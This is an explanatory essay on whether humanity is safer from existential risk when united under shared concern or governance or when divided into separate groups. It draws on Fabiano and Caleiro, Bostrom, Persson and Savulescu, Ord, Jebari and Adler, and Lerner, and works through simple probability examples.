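# Global altruism and existential risk: when humanity is safer united and when it is safer divided

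## What global altruism is supposed to protect against

Global altruism is a willingness to make sacrifices for the good of any human being, whatever group that person belongs to. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Some of the people who worry most about existential risk want much more global altruism. They reason that nuclear war and climate change threaten everyone, and that humanity will get through such dangers only if people care about everyone and act together. Others think a united humanity would be in more danger, because one failure could then bring down all of it.

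Both ideas appear in *What Got Us Here Won't Get Us There*, a short essay by João Fabiano, a philosopher at Oxford, and Diego Caleiro, an anthropologist at Berkeley. It had appeared by 2015 on Oxford's Practical Ethics blog and on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for discussing how to do the most good with one's time and money. Fabiano and Caleiro start with how the largest group of cooperators kept growing, as single cells joined into bodies and hunter-gatherers eventually gave way to the European Union. A forum reader objected that empires also break up, and that cells, unlike people, have no intentions. Fabiano and Caleiro doubt that evolution alone will extend the trend to the whole planet in time to prevent severe risks.

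Fabiano and Caleiro ask how humanity could deliberately achieve "massive global cooperation", by which they mean a world with no strong subgroups competing aggressively with one another or with the whole. Arguably, such a world would sharply reduce the risks that come from humanity's failure to cooperate on a large scale, and would preserve human values even where those values are a handicap in evolutionary competition. They leave open whether humanity needs cooperation on this scale or whether something else would be enough.

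They then find three obstacles. Subgroups re-form because families, friendships and leaders give people reasons to favour some people over others. Altruism seems to need aggression because, on their account, a group with no hostility to outsiders has no defence against a hostile one. Risks also become correlated, because people who depend on one another and grow more alike are vulnerable to the same shocks.

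Re-forming subgroups and hostile neighbours would keep humanity from reaching massive cooperation, but reaching it would create another problem, correlated risk. The paper points out that few disasters would destroy every nation at once, so having separate nations protects the species. Merging them into one would remove that variety. The paper compares the result to a population in which everybody has the same immune system, so that whatever kills one person will probably kill them all. It tentatively suggests that society split into separate groups when existential danger rises and merge again afterwards, while acknowledging that this looks like science fiction.

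A reader of the forum copy was understandably puzzled, having thought that the entire point of global altruism was to guard against existential risk. The reader suggested that whether global altruism is a good idea at all might depend on the nature of the risk.

### What counts as an existential risk

The usual definition of existential risk comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), which counts a risk as existential if it threatens to end Earth-originating intelligent life too early or to permanently destroy most of what that life could have become. In an earlier paper, *Existential Risks*, Bostrom sorted risks by how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover. A person can recover from a broken leg, but not from death or a life sentence in prison. A country can recover from a recession, but genocide is final for its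 victims. An existential catastrophe would be one from which humanity as a whole could not recover.

An existential catastrophe is therefore much more than a very large disaster. Bostrom borrows a comparison from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who asked readers to imagine peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought most people see the biggest difference between peace and the 99% war. He saw a far bigger one between the two wars, because only the second prevents all later human history.

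Bostrom estimates how many future lives are at stake. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can support a billion people at a time, each living about a hundred years, there could be ten million billion future lives. Cutting the risk of losing them by one millionth of one percentage point would then be worth, on average, a hundred million lives. His estimate leaves out space settlement, which would make the total far larger. It also assumes that a future life counts for as much as a present one.

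Not everyone accepts that assumption. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) notes that some theories of population ethics give no clear verdict on how bad extinction would be, and that people who value relieving suffering far more than creating happiness may not think it bad at all. But she also describes disasters that humanity survives, and she expects that many of these sceptics would still count some of them as catastrophes. A nuclear war or pandemic might reduce the survivors to subsistence, with advanced civilisation never returning. Extreme climate change might permanently shrink the number of people the Earth can feed. An oppressive regime might use advanced technology to take permanent control of the world.

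The permanent world regime matters a good deal here because it can only happen to a world under one ruler. Bostrom lists a milder version, in which a stable global regime blocks further technological change and humanity stagnates. Both philosophers therefore count some forms of unity among the dangers. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) still uses the broad definition, applying it to artificial intelligence. It separates extinction from irreversible collapse and from a permanent loss of human influence, on the grounds that a death toll cannot measure all three.

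Parfit's comparison also explains why the structure of society matters. If nearly everything of value lies in the future, a few surviving communities that can rebuild are worth enormously more than none. Someone who only wanted to minimise deaths in the next disaster would have less reason to care whether any survivors could rebuild.

### Why altruism came into it

How people feel about one another does not affect whether an asteroid strikes or a supervolcano erupts. Humanity has survived such natural hazards for hundreds of thousands of years, and Bostrom concludes that they are unlikely to cause human extinction in the next hundred. He expects most of the danger to come from human activity, especially new technologies, which humanity has no record of surviving. When he wrote, estimates of 10 to 20% for the total existential risk this century were fairly typical among people who had examined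 the question, though he stresses that they rest heavily on subjective judgment.

If people cause the danger, improving them morally might reduce it. The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu built an argument on this idea, and their argument is the source of the "Ultimate Harm" that Fabiano and Caleiro wanted cooperation to prevent. *Probing the risks of moral enhancement* (Fabiano, 2018) sets out the argument. Human generosity and fairness evolved in small groups and work well there, but they work badly between countries and between strangers from different backgrounds. Technology keeps giving more people more destructive power, and someone who can kill many people usually can't save as many. Ensuring that nobody ever uses such power requires cooperation on a very large scale. Persson and Savulescu conclude that humanity has a duty to pursue moral enhancement, which means using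 technology, such as drugs, to improve people's moral dispositions.

In *Climate Change, Cooperation, and Moral Bioenhancement*, Handfield, Huang and Simpson (2016) agree that human moral judgment is poorly suited to problems like climate change, because these problems are global in scope and remote in time. But after surveying research on what makes people cooperate, they expect significant obstacles to making people more trusting and altruistic by medical means.

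Fabiano and Caleiro have both grown more hopeful since their original essay. Fabiano ended his thesis by calling moral enhancement extremely desirable, provided that a theory of virtue guides it. In *Altruism* (2021), Caleiro concluded that altruism can spread to larger scales, though he does not think this will happen by itself.

### Altruism, coordination and public goods

Altruism is helping others at some sacrifice, and it is global when the helper does not mind who those others are. Someone who sends money to earthquake victims in a country they will never visit is a global altruist in a small way. Bostrom calls this attitude an "impersonal concern for humankind as a whole". He thinks there is too little unrestricted altruism to use it on projects that do little good.

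Parochial altruism is a willingness to make sacrifices for one's own group, combined with hostility to outsiders. A football supporter shows both when he lends his last twenty pounds to a fellow fan and then starts a fight with the visitors. *Less cooperation, please* (Fabiano, 2015) uses "parochialism" a little more loosely, to mean a preference for cooperating with one's own group that sometimes extends to harming others. Fabiano argues that global warming and nuclear disarmament are mainly problems between large groups, so a drug that made people kinder only to their own side could make both problems worse.

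Coordination means choosing actions jointly, whatever the motive. Caleiro gives the example of the Sabbath commandment, which gets observant Jews to rest together on Saturday and Christians on Sunday. Believers may keep it out of love for their neighbours, for the pleasure of a shared day off, or for fear of what the neighbours will say, but within each faith they all rest on the same day.

A public good is something that benefits people whether or not they helped to pay for it. A report on Oxford's Practical Ethics blog about a seminar by the psychologists Robert Rogers and Paul van Lange uses motorways as its example. Each driver would do best by using the road and dodging the tax that maintains it, but if every driver did so, there would be no road. A country can put up toll gates to exclude drivers who don't pay, but a global public good benefits everyone on Earth and nobody can be excluded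 from it. If one country deflects an asteroid, the countries that paid nothing survive as well.

### Three things that people call unity

People who disagree about whether humanity should be "united" often mean different things by the word. They may be thinking of concern (whom people care about), decisions (whether one body or many makes them), or connection (how much groups travel, trade, and rely on each other's food or machines). Each is a matter of degree, and a society can be much more united in one than in another.

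Rivals can cooperate without any concern for each other. The best-known demonstration is a tournament between computer programs, which Caleiro recounts. In each round, both programs chose whether to cooperate or cheat, and a program scored highest by cheating a partner that cooperated. The winner, tit for tat, cooperated in the first round and then copied its partner's previous move. Two such programs will cooperate for a hundred rounds without having any feelings about each other. Two hostile countries could share a river in the same way, each letting water through for as long as the other does. But self-interest can fail to sustain cooperation if both sides know which round is the last. Each gains by cheating in that round, which removes the reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first.

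Altruists can also act alone. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who has written a book on existential risk, keeps only a graduate student's salary and gives away the rest of his university pay. He didn't need a committee's approval to do this. A million people like Ord would share a concern for all humanity, but they would still make decisions separately and could interfere with one another's efforts.

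Finally, allies can close their borders to each other. In March 2020, Australia and New Zealand each shut its border to most of the other's citizens to slow the spread of Covid-19, and they remained close allies throughout. The permanent world dictatorship that Greaves describes is the opposite case, with a single decision-maker and, in all likelihood, very little concern for others.

The World Economic Forum's *Global Cooperation* (2025) scores cooperation separately in five areas: commerce and investment, technology, the natural environment, health, and security. These areas can require different things. Trade is largely a matter of connection, while peace is largely a matter of restraint between separate governments. If trade grew and wars spread in the same year, whether the world had become more united would depend on which of the two one looked at.

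Keeping the scales apart exposes a gap in Fabiano and Caleiro's original argument. They define massive cooperation as the absence of aggressive competition between groups, and they don't mention travel, trade or a common government in that definition. But when they explain why cooperation would make everyone vulnerable to the same shocks, they imagine humanity as "only one nation", with its parts dependent on each other and its people increasingly alike. A reader of the Oxford copy made a similar leap, warning that such stable cooperation would certainly be a tyranny. Caring about foreigners does not by itself spread disease across borders or give anyone power over the whole world.

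Global altruism could well lead to more connection between countries and more central decision-making. A country that trusts its neighbours has less reason to keep its own grain reserve or vaccine factory, and people who care about a distant disaster may want a body with the power to prevent it. But this is a claim about how societies behave, and it needs separate evidence.

### Four answers

Writers on the question give four main answers.

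1. Humanity should unite, because the worst dangers come from people's failure to care about everyone and to act together, as Persson and Savulescu argue.
2. Humanity should stay divided, at least in part, so that whatever destroys one group leaves others alive to carry on.
3. Altruism matters less than incentives and procedures, since morality, as Oliver Hauser and David Rand put it in a guest post on the Practical Ethics blog, "doesn't always have the final word".
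4. The right structure depends on the risk, as the puzzled forum reader suggested, so that some dangers call for unity and others for separation.

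## The case for acting as one world

The moral argument for unity starts from the claim that doing harm is easier than doing good. Persson and Savulescu (2011) argue in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* that most drivers could kill several pedestrians on any day they drive through a city, but very few will ever get the chance to save as many. The same is true of disease. Smallpox killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century, and the World Health Organization needed ten years and a programme covering every country to eradicate it. Someone who deliberately released a modified strain could kill as many people in far less time.

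The worst possible harm is what Persson and Savulescu call "Ultimate Harm", making worthwhile life on this planet impossible for ever. Nobody can do an equal amount of good, because nobody can guarantee that worthwhile life will go on for ever. A handful of states acquired the power to cause Ultimate Harm in the middle of the twentieth century. Persson and Savulescu expect that perhaps millions of people will have it this century, through biological weapons, artificial intelligence and other technologies. Among so many people, some are bound to want to use it.

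Moral feelings that evolved in small groups offer little protection against this, and *Towards a systematic evaluation of moral bioenhancement* lists a bias towards the near future among their weaknesses. Persson and Savulescu want to strengthen altruism and the sense of justice, which they regard as the core of morality. They think education has improved people far less than technology has empowered them in the some two and a half thousand years since Confucius, Buddha and Socrates. People often know what is right but are too weak-willed to do it. Persson and Savulescu therefore want research into drugs and genetic methods as well as education.

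Persson and Savulescu think this could work because altruism and the sense of justice have a biological basis, and identical twins tend to resemble each other in both. That is rather thin evidence, since a trait can be partly inherited even if no drug can improve it. They also admit that the techniques are not imminent and may well come too late. In the later *Moral Hard‐Wiring and Moral Enhancement*, they deny that biomedical enhancement would be a "magic bullet" and see it as one measure alongside cultural and social ones.

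### Harris's objection

In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, the bioethicist John Harris (2010) thinks such methods would threaten people's freedom. He starts from Milton's *Paradise Lost*, in which God says he made man "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". Harris thinks people deserve no credit for doing right if they cannot do wrong. He adds that he would not wish to give up freedom even to survive, though he might lack the courage to choose freedom.

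Persson and Savulescu reply that moral enhancement would not take away the freedom to do wrong. If people are free even though causes fully determine what they do, enhancement only changes the causes, so that people more often do what they think is good, and they are as free as before. If people are free only because nothing fully determines their choices, then no drug can fully determine them either, and people remain free to do wrong. Enhanced people would find cruelty impossible only in the sense that kind people already do.

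This is a good answer to Milton, but it doesn't settle who would administer the drugs. Persson and Savulescu first argued that enhancement should be compulsory. As *The epidemiology of moral bioenhancement* explains, they reasoned that the people most likely to cause ultimate harm are the least likely to volunteer. In *Better living through chemistry*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow objects that whoever does the enhancing has power over the enhanced. He thinks this can make people unfree even if the power only stops them from doing wrong. Persson and Savulescu have since moved away from compulsion, which makes the proposal much less alarming but lets would-be mass murderers decline the treatment.

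The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Moral enhancement won't work for the very reason it is claimed to* (2014) points out another problem. If people are as morally defective as the argument supposes, the people who design the programme will be too.

Harris has practical objections too. Catastrophe can come from incompetence as easily as from malice, and making people kinder doesn't make them more competent. Persson and Savulescu agree, and claim only that moral improvement is necessary, not that it is enough. Harris also reads them as wanting to hold back cognitive enhancement (making people cleverer) until moral enhancement is ready, which would delay cures and lead to deaths. Gordon and Ragonese, in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, add that the delay would hold up moral enhancement as well. Persson and Savulescu reply that they never proposed waiting and would like both.

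### What altruism does to a collective problem

A simple example suggests how much could change if people became more altruistic. Ten parties, which might be people or countries, each decide whether to pay 5. Every payment gives 1 to each of the ten, including the payer. If all ten pay, each receives 10 and comes out 5 ahead. But whatever the others do, paying costs a party 5 and returns only 1 to it, so a selfish party refuses. If all ten are selfish, nobody gets anything.

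Now let α be the weight that a party gives to each other party's benefit. A selfish party has an α of 0, and a party that counts everyone's benefit equally with its own has an α of 1. Paying brings 1 to the party itself and 1 to each of nine others, so it pays when

1 + 9α > 5, that is, when α > 4/9.

Each party will contribute, even if it expects nobody else to, once it cares about the others slightly less than half as much as it cares about itself. This threshold falls as the number of beneficiaries grows. If the same contribution gave 1 to each of 200 parties, an α of just over 2% would be enough.

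But the altruism has to be global. If the ten parties are split into two camps of five and each party cares only about its own camp, cooperation is worthwhile for a party only when 1 + 4α > 5, so α has to be greater than 1. Each party would have to care more about each of the others in its camp than about itself. Hostility to the other camp would make cooperation harder still. *Moral Enhancement Should Target Self-Interest and Cognitive Capacity* defines moral enhancement in a way that avoids this problem. An intervention qualifies only if it makes someone more likely to consider another person's welfare without making them less likely to consider anyone else's.

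Altruism can also increase greatly without changing anyone's decision. If everyone's α rose from 0.1 to 0.4, a large moral advance, all ten parties would still refuse to contribute.

### One authority at the top

The ten parties could also solve their problem without changing their motives. A single authority acting for all ten would compare a cost of 5 with a benefit of 10 and make everyone contribute. Albert Einstein wanted a similar authority for nuclear weapons. Social Europe's *Kant, Einstein and 'perpetual peace'* quotes his 1947 call for a supranational police force based on world law.

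In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) gave the name "singleton" to a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, which can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control major matters such as taxes and territory. The most familiar kind would be a world authority able to enforce its rules everywhere. Bostrom also counts a moral code that spreads to everyone because its followers favour one another, provided that it produces effectively coordinated action. A singleton could therefore, in principle, exist without a world government. All singletons can solve global coordination problems, such as arms races.

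Bostrom later argued that humanity's survival might depend on this ability. His paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and humanity cannot put a ball back. Atomic bombs turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. If a battery, some glass and a piece of metal had been enough, no government could have kept the secret for long.

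Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop their own citizens from committing crimes, and nobody can reliably make states cooperate. People also have a wide range of motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He sets the threshold for devastation well short of an existential catastrophe, at the death of 15% of the world's population or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade.

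Bostrom describes four kinds of vulnerability, and more altruism would help with some of them much more than with others.

| Vulnerability | How the disaster happens | What more altruism would do | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Easy nukes" | Mass destruction becomes so easy that a few malicious individuals are enough | Little, unless it reached practically everyone | Preventive policing in every country |
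| "Safe first strike" | Powerful states gain by attacking before their rivals do | A good deal, since only a few governments have to change | Global governance |
| "Worse global warming" | Huge numbers of people each do slight damage for private gain | Something, where the private gain is small | Global governance |
| "Surprising strangelets" | A technology has a hidden danger, and well-meaning people use it | Nothing directly | More caution and better risk assessment |

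Persson and Savulescu worry most about the easy-weapons case, but their remedy works poorly there. Bostrom thinks that halving the number of people who want to destroy civilisation might reduce this risk by only 5 or 10%, because the remaining half could easily be enough. For dangers that come from many small temptations, he imagines an action that saves each person some share of their income but devastates civilisation if half the world takes it. He suspects that a saving of less than 1% would tempt half of humanity. Making people altruistic enough to hold out until the saving reached 2% would help only if the saving was between 1 and 2%. Greater altruism is more promising against a first strike, since rival powers would have much less to fear if they felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do.

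Bostrom therefore considers two protections, preventive policing and global governance. In the most extreme version of preventive policing, everyone would wear a device around the neck with cameras and microphones, software would analyze the recordings, and officers would investigate anything suspicious. This would cost $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output. Global governance could make states cooperate when the stakes are highest, for instance by ordering them to dismantle their nuclear weapons and sending inspectors. Some dangers would require both. If one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, a single country that refused to monitor its citizens would endanger everybody else.

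Waiting until a particular danger appears could leave too little time to act. Both sides in the Cold War knew that nuclear weapons could destroy them, yet decades of effort achieved only limited disarmament. A new danger might leave only days. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too much on governance. Nobody has a good way of estimating how likely a black ball is, and Bostrom's most vivid example turned out to be physically impossible. Bostrom's argument is best taken as the conditional claim that if such a technology is coming, goodwill and ordinary treaties probably won't be enough.

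### One culprit is enough

Much of the case for a world authority depends on how many parties can cause a disaster on their own. Suppose that each of 200 states has a 1% chance of causing one, independently of the others. The chance that a particular state causes no disaster is 0.99. The chance that none of the 200 does is 0.99 multiplied by itself 200 times, or about 13%. So the chance that at least one does is

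1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 0.87, or about 87%.

If each of about 200 states had an independent 1% chance of causing a global catastrophe, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 87%, even though every government could truthfully tell its voters that it was 99% safe. Halving each state's risk would lower the combined risk only to 63%. To lower it to 1%, each state would have to reduce its own risk to about one in 20,000.

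The states don't have to be wicked, either. Bostrom notes that if enough well-meaning parties can each act alone, one of them will probably take even a very unwise action. He and his colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. A world authority that could stop all 200 states would replace 200 chances of disaster with one, which would be much safer if the authority were about as careful as an ordinary state.

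Real states are not independent, though. They read the same science and learn from each other's accidents, so they tend to be careful or careless together, which would make the true figure lower than 87%. Most states also cannot cause a global disaster. Nine have nuclear weapons, and if each had a 1% chance of causing a disaster, the combined chance would be under 9%. The larger figure applies to the world that Bostrom, Persson and Savulescu fear, in which many more parties have such power.

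### Safety that lasts

Humanity has to keep avoiding disaster, because even a small risk adds up if it never goes away. Toby Ord uses the term existential security for a condition in which existential risk is low and stays low. In his example, quoted in the forum essay *What is existential security*, a steady risk of 1% per century would give humanity another 100 centuries on average, which is only 5% of the time it has survived so far. If the risk instead began at 1% and fell by a tenth every century, humanity would have about a 90% chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe. The essay adds that a steady risk would also provide existential security if it were tiny. One chance in 100 trillion per year adds up to about 1% over a trillion years.

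Ord discussed the politics of this in *What kind of institution is needed for existential security?* (2022), written for the United Nations' *Human Development Report*. In an extract included in *To face down existential risks like climate change and nuclear war*, he calls existential security "inherently international" because the risks cross borders and humanity must not succumb even once. He looks to international institutions and coordination, which fall well short of a world government.

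Ord also wants people to change what they care about. In *Why it's time for a new ethical perspective on humanity*, he asks readers to adopt the perspective of humanity as a whole, including the hundred billion people who have already lived and the generations to come. His version of unity consists of shared concern and joint decisions. He does not claim that closer connection is safer in itself, and he observes that each big step towards integration has brought disease, such as the Black Death, which travelled along new trade routes.

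### Will the world unite anyway?

The most ambitious recent version of the case is *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance* (Jebari and Adler, 2025), from the Institute for Futures Studies, a Swedish research foundation. It argues that the world will probably unite and will then be much safer from extinction. It does so to defend the idea that humanity is living through a "time of perils", a few centuries of unusually high risk followed by lasting safety. Ord puts the risk of extinction or irreversible collapse this century at about one in six. If the risk stayed that high in every century, it would be 84% over a thousand years.

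They define a world system of governance as global institutions that significantly reduce the risk of war between states, have accepted authority to settle disputes, and make cooperation much easier. It could be anything from a voluntary union of sovereign states to a world state with a monopoly on force. Such a system lowers the risk of war by definition, which makes part of their argument too easy. They need to show that institutions fitting the definition will come about.

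Jebari and Adler are more convincing when they describe the damage that rivalry does even without a war. The Soviet Union built a bioweapons programme that could produce up to 90 tons of weaponised smallpox, and in 1979 it accidentally released anthrax spores. States that did not fear each other would have had much less reason to run such risks. Jebari and Adler also expect a world system to tax or sanction countries that leave others to cut emissions. They expect it to free some of the world's military spending, which was $2.4 trillion in 2023, though they admit that nobody can guarantee the money would go towards reducing risk.

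Readers of *Singleton*, a forum post on world government, argued about whether unity would bring peace. One suspected that wars between states would become conflicts within one state. Another answered that warring political parties are generally less dangerous than warring nations. That is true of parties without armies, but in the looser unions that Jebari and Adler allow, members might keep their weapons. *Singleton* contrasted forests, which many countries manage quite well, with the seas, where fishing fleets have done terrible damage because countries did not cooperate. A reader pointed out that a government can make a logging company responsible for a particular plot of forest, which is much harder to do with fish.

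To show that a world system is likely, Jebari and Adler turn to three theories of international relations.

Realism holds that states put their own security first because no higher power protects them. In 1947 the realist James Burnham argued that nuclear weapons would either destroy civilisation or lead to a world empire. Nearly eighty years later, neither has happened. Daniel Deudney, whom Jebari and Adler also class as a realist, opposes a centralised world state and wants institutions that require several separate authorities to agree before anyone can use the most destructive weapons. His proposal describes how to be safe but gives little reason to expect that states will adopt it.

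Constructivists hold that ideas such as honour and recognition shape what states do. Alexander Wendt argues that people and states will go on struggling until others recognise them as equals, and that only a world state can guarantee such recognition. He guesses that a world state will take about 200 years to form. But people also want recognition as members of particular groups, which has led many to demand their own state. Even if Wendt is right, two more centuries at Ord's estimate of a one in six risk per century would mean a 31% chance of catastrophe before the world state arrived.

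Liberalism here is the view that trade, institutions and democracy make states peaceful. France and Germany pooled their coal and steel after the Second World War so that they could not fight each other again, and the European Union grew out of that arrangement. Jebari and Adler note that world trade rose from about 25% of world output in 1972 to about 63% in 2022. But Russia invaded Ukraine that same year, so the growth in trade is little help in predicting when states will stop fighting. The theory also depends on democracy spreading almost everywhere and lasting.

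The agreement among the three theories is weaker support than it may look, because they disagree about what drives states and where the process will end. For instance, if the realist John Mearsheimer is right that institutions only reflect the interests of powerful states, the world cannot unite by the liberal route. Jebari and Adler largely leave that objection for liberals to answer. They respond to his other point, that oceans prevent any one state from dominating the world, by noting how far modern forces can reach. That reach makes it more feasible to unite the world by conquest, which is a worrying way to do it.

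Jebari and Adler have a better answer to the philosopher David Thorstad, who doubts that unity would help much. He estimates that a world state would have only about twenty times as much reason to prevent extinction as the American government, which already has reason to protect about 4% of humanity. They reply that the benefit comes from removing the rivalry between states, not from making one government care more. The example of the ten parties supports this, since an authority acting for all of them solves the problem even if every party stays selfish.

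The world system must also last, because a time of perils has to end for good. On this point, Jebari and Adler rely mostly on each theory's supporters, who expect their preferred system to be stable. The paper makes a world system of governance look possible and probably helpful against extinction, but it does not show that one is likely to arrive in time.

### What a united world would have to get right

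All of this assumes that a united world would judge correctly. In 1954 American scientists tested a hydrogen bomb that they expected to yield about 6 megatons, and at most 8. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that only one of the two kinds of lithium in it would contribute to the explosion. Bostrom uses the term "surprising strangelets" for vulnerabilities of this sort, in which even perfectly coordinated parties would go ahead because they have the science wrong. The name comes from an imagined physics experiment that converts the planet into an exotic form of matter. A world authority could forbid other laboratories from running such an experiment and still approve one itself by mistake.

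The case also assumes that a united world could undo its mistakes. When a single country adopts a ruinous economic system, its people can leave, its rivals can overtake it, and its reformers can point to somewhere better. Bostrom observes that none of these corrections would be available if the whole world had made the same choice, and a tyrannical world authority might be able to prevent any others. This is in tension with Ord's requirement that safety should last, since institutions that nobody can dismantle will preserve errors as well as protections. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might deliberately maintain a variety of societies, leaving the world considerably divided under a single authority.

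## The case for keeping humanity divided

Living apart has sometimes saved people from disasters that ruined others. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's population in the fourteenth century, but it never reached the Americas, because nobody carried it across the Atlantic. Supporters of division want humanity to keep some of this protection.

Fabiano and Caleiro fear that a merged humanity would lose its resilience, because its parts would depend on one another and its people would be more alike. Borders are much better at stopping a failure from spreading than at protecting people who share a weakness. A closed border can stop an infection, but it cannot help two countries if a drought kills the variety of wheat they both live on.

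### Separate groups and shared causes

Suppose that humanity consists of five groups of equal size. Each has a 10% chance of perishing over some period, and what happens to one has no bearing on the others. The chance that all five perish is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.00001,

or one in 100,000. If the five merged into one society with the same 10% chance of perishing, extinction would be 10,000 times more likely.

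Now add a 1% chance of something that kills all five groups at once, such as a very large asteroid. The total becomes

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.00001 ≈ 0.01001,

or about 1%. Nearly all of the remaining danger comes from the shared cause, and more groups would hardly reduce it. With two groups the total would be about 2%, with three it would be 1.1%, and even a hundred groups could not bring it below 1%. Halving the shared risk, on the other hand, would roughly halve the total.

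Division protects humanity only against failures that are separate, and sovereign countries can still share the same weaknesses. In July 2024 a faulty update from one security company, CrowdStrike, crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. It disrupted airlines, banks and hospitals on several continents because they all relied on the same product.

Leaving the shared cause aside, a tenth of humanity dies on average in this example whether the groups merge or not. If they stay separate, there is also a 41% chance (1 − 0.9^5) that at least one of the five dies out. But anyone who agrees with Parfit that the death of everyone is far worse than the death of nearly everyone should still prefer five separate groups.

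But the case for division assumes that each group's failure harms only that group. If each group had a 10% chance of a laboratory accident that released a virus fatal to the whole species, five separate groups would have a 41% chance of causing extinction, compared with 10% for one merged group. This is why Bostrom worries about having many parties who can each act alone.

### Lerner's case against global governance

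In the Book of Genesis, people who all speak one language start building a tower to heaven, and God stops them by confusing their speech and scattering them across the Earth. In *The Tower of Babel Revisited*, the law professor Craig Lerner (2018) treats the tower as a shelter against another Flood and suggests that people may have reason to be grateful that it failed. He opposes "global governance", which generally means that nations give up some of their sovereignty. His six objections are therefore mostly about who makes decisions.

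Lerner doubts that nations will ever agree, because most disasters would hurt some of them much more than others. January temperatures in the Siberian city of Yakutsk average −38°C, and he does not expect its residents to accept new taxes to prevent global warming. Germany covers so little of the Earth's surface that an asteroid that hits Earth has only a 0.07% chance of hitting Germany directly. Some countries also have much to gain from artificial intelligence and nanotechnology, and Lerner thinks voluntary codes of conduct will not restrain scientists who can win money and fame by ignoring them.

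These are reasons to expect little cooperation, but they don't show that countries would be safer without it. They are also least convincing for the disasters that threaten extinction. Lerner accepts that an asteroid more than ten kilometres wide would probably wipe out humanity, so it would make no difference to Germans whether it landed in Bavaria or the Pacific. He answers that nobody can do anything about the threats that would hit everyone, such as a nearby supernova. Astronomers can look for large asteroids, though, and countries might be able to deflect one with enough warning.

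Even if nations agreed, Lerner expects that a global body would make poor judgments. People in a group tend to adopt what they take to be the consensus, a habit the psychologist Irving Janis called groupthink. In 1983 a CIA analyst wrote an eight-page memo on the Soviet Union's intractable problems, including its low birth rate and crumbling economy, but very few people shared his view that it might soon collapse. Almost no analyst before September 2001 imagined that terrorists would use airliners as weapons. Israel failed to foresee the attack of 1973 even though enemy tanks were gathering at its borders.

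These are good examples of groupthink, but they all come from national governments, the bodies Lerner would rather trust. Having many sovereign states did not prevent the mistakes. Lerner could fairly reply that it limited the damage, since an intelligence failure in one country leaves the others standing, while a world body's failure might not.

Lerner also thinks that separate governments learn more because they try different things. Americans often describe their states as laboratories for testing laws, and the legal scholar John McGinnis points out that varied policies produce more data about what works. But American states can experiment safely partly because they share a federal government and do not go to war with one another, so their example supports local freedom under a common authority better than it supports full independence. Lerner also cites a sceptic, the law professor Erwin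 Chemerinsky, who notes that Congress could try different approaches in different parts of the country.

Lerner also gives the example of the television series *The Walking Dead*, in which survivors of a plague go to the Centers for Disease Control for help and find it useless and dangerous. He concedes that in a real health crisis, a decisive cure would most likely come from central government planning.

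Lerner's argument about redundancy is stronger. If three independent safety systems each fail 1% of the time, all three will fail at once one time in a million. If ten teams each have a 10% chance of solving a problem, there is a 65% chance that at least one of them will. Lerner says that ten teams of five would do considerably better than the same fifty people working together. He gives no figure for the group of fifty, so the comparison depends on how much harm groupthink does.

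The search for a Covid-19 vaccine partly supports him. Merck abandoned both of its candidates in January 2021, but by then vaccines from Pfizer and Moderna were already in use. It helped that the companies made their decisions separately, but they were also closely connected, because they could all work from a genome sequence that Chinese scientists had shared with the world.

Lerner acknowledges that truly independent systems are hard to make. The joints in the space shuttle's booster rockets had more than one rubber seal in case one failed. In January 1986 freezing weather stiffened all the seals at once, and the shuttle Challenger broke apart, killing all seven people on board. Lerner also cites research on engineering teams, which found that designers with similar professional backgrounds tend to produce similar designs even when they work apart. He concludes that redundancy requires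 groups with different cultures and assumptions. National borders don't guarantee such differences, because nuclear engineers in two rival countries may well think more like each other than like the farmers in their own.

Lerner also prefers nations because voters can hold a national government to account. He complains that "governance" is a vague word that lets elites act for the world without anyone being able to say who elected them, and he sees some risk that a global body would become a tyranny. He cites NASA, which Congress funds and oversees, as evidence that accountable governments get results. NASA has done most of the work of finding dangerous asteroids, and its budget for the task was about $40 million a year when Lerner wrote.

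NASA is a good example, but Lerner's other model, the Manhattan Project, is a poor one. The United States built an atomic bomb remarkably quickly, but voters could not hold anyone accountable for a project they had never heard of, and Harry Truman learned the details only after he became president. Lerner's argument is also in tension with what Lerner says about Yakutsk, because a government that answers only to its own voters has little reason to protect foreigners from a danger that its country profits from.

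### Rivalry as a motive

Lerner's last argument is that people will do more for their own group than for humanity. When President Kennedy said in 1962 that "we choose to go to the moon", by "we" he meant Americans, and he promised that they would get there before the Soviet Union. Scientists compete too, as when Charles Darwin hurried natural selection into print so that Alfred Wallace would not get the credit.

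Lerner's oldest example is the Persian invasion of Greece. The oracle at Delphi seemed to advise the Greeks to flee, but the Athenian leader Themistocles obtained a second prophecy and interpreted it as an instruction to prepare a navy. Lerner thinks it fortunate that no common government bound Athens to the majority view. This is a fair argument for letting one group dissent, but the Greeks won by fighting as allies, and within fifty years Athens and Sparta were at war with each other.

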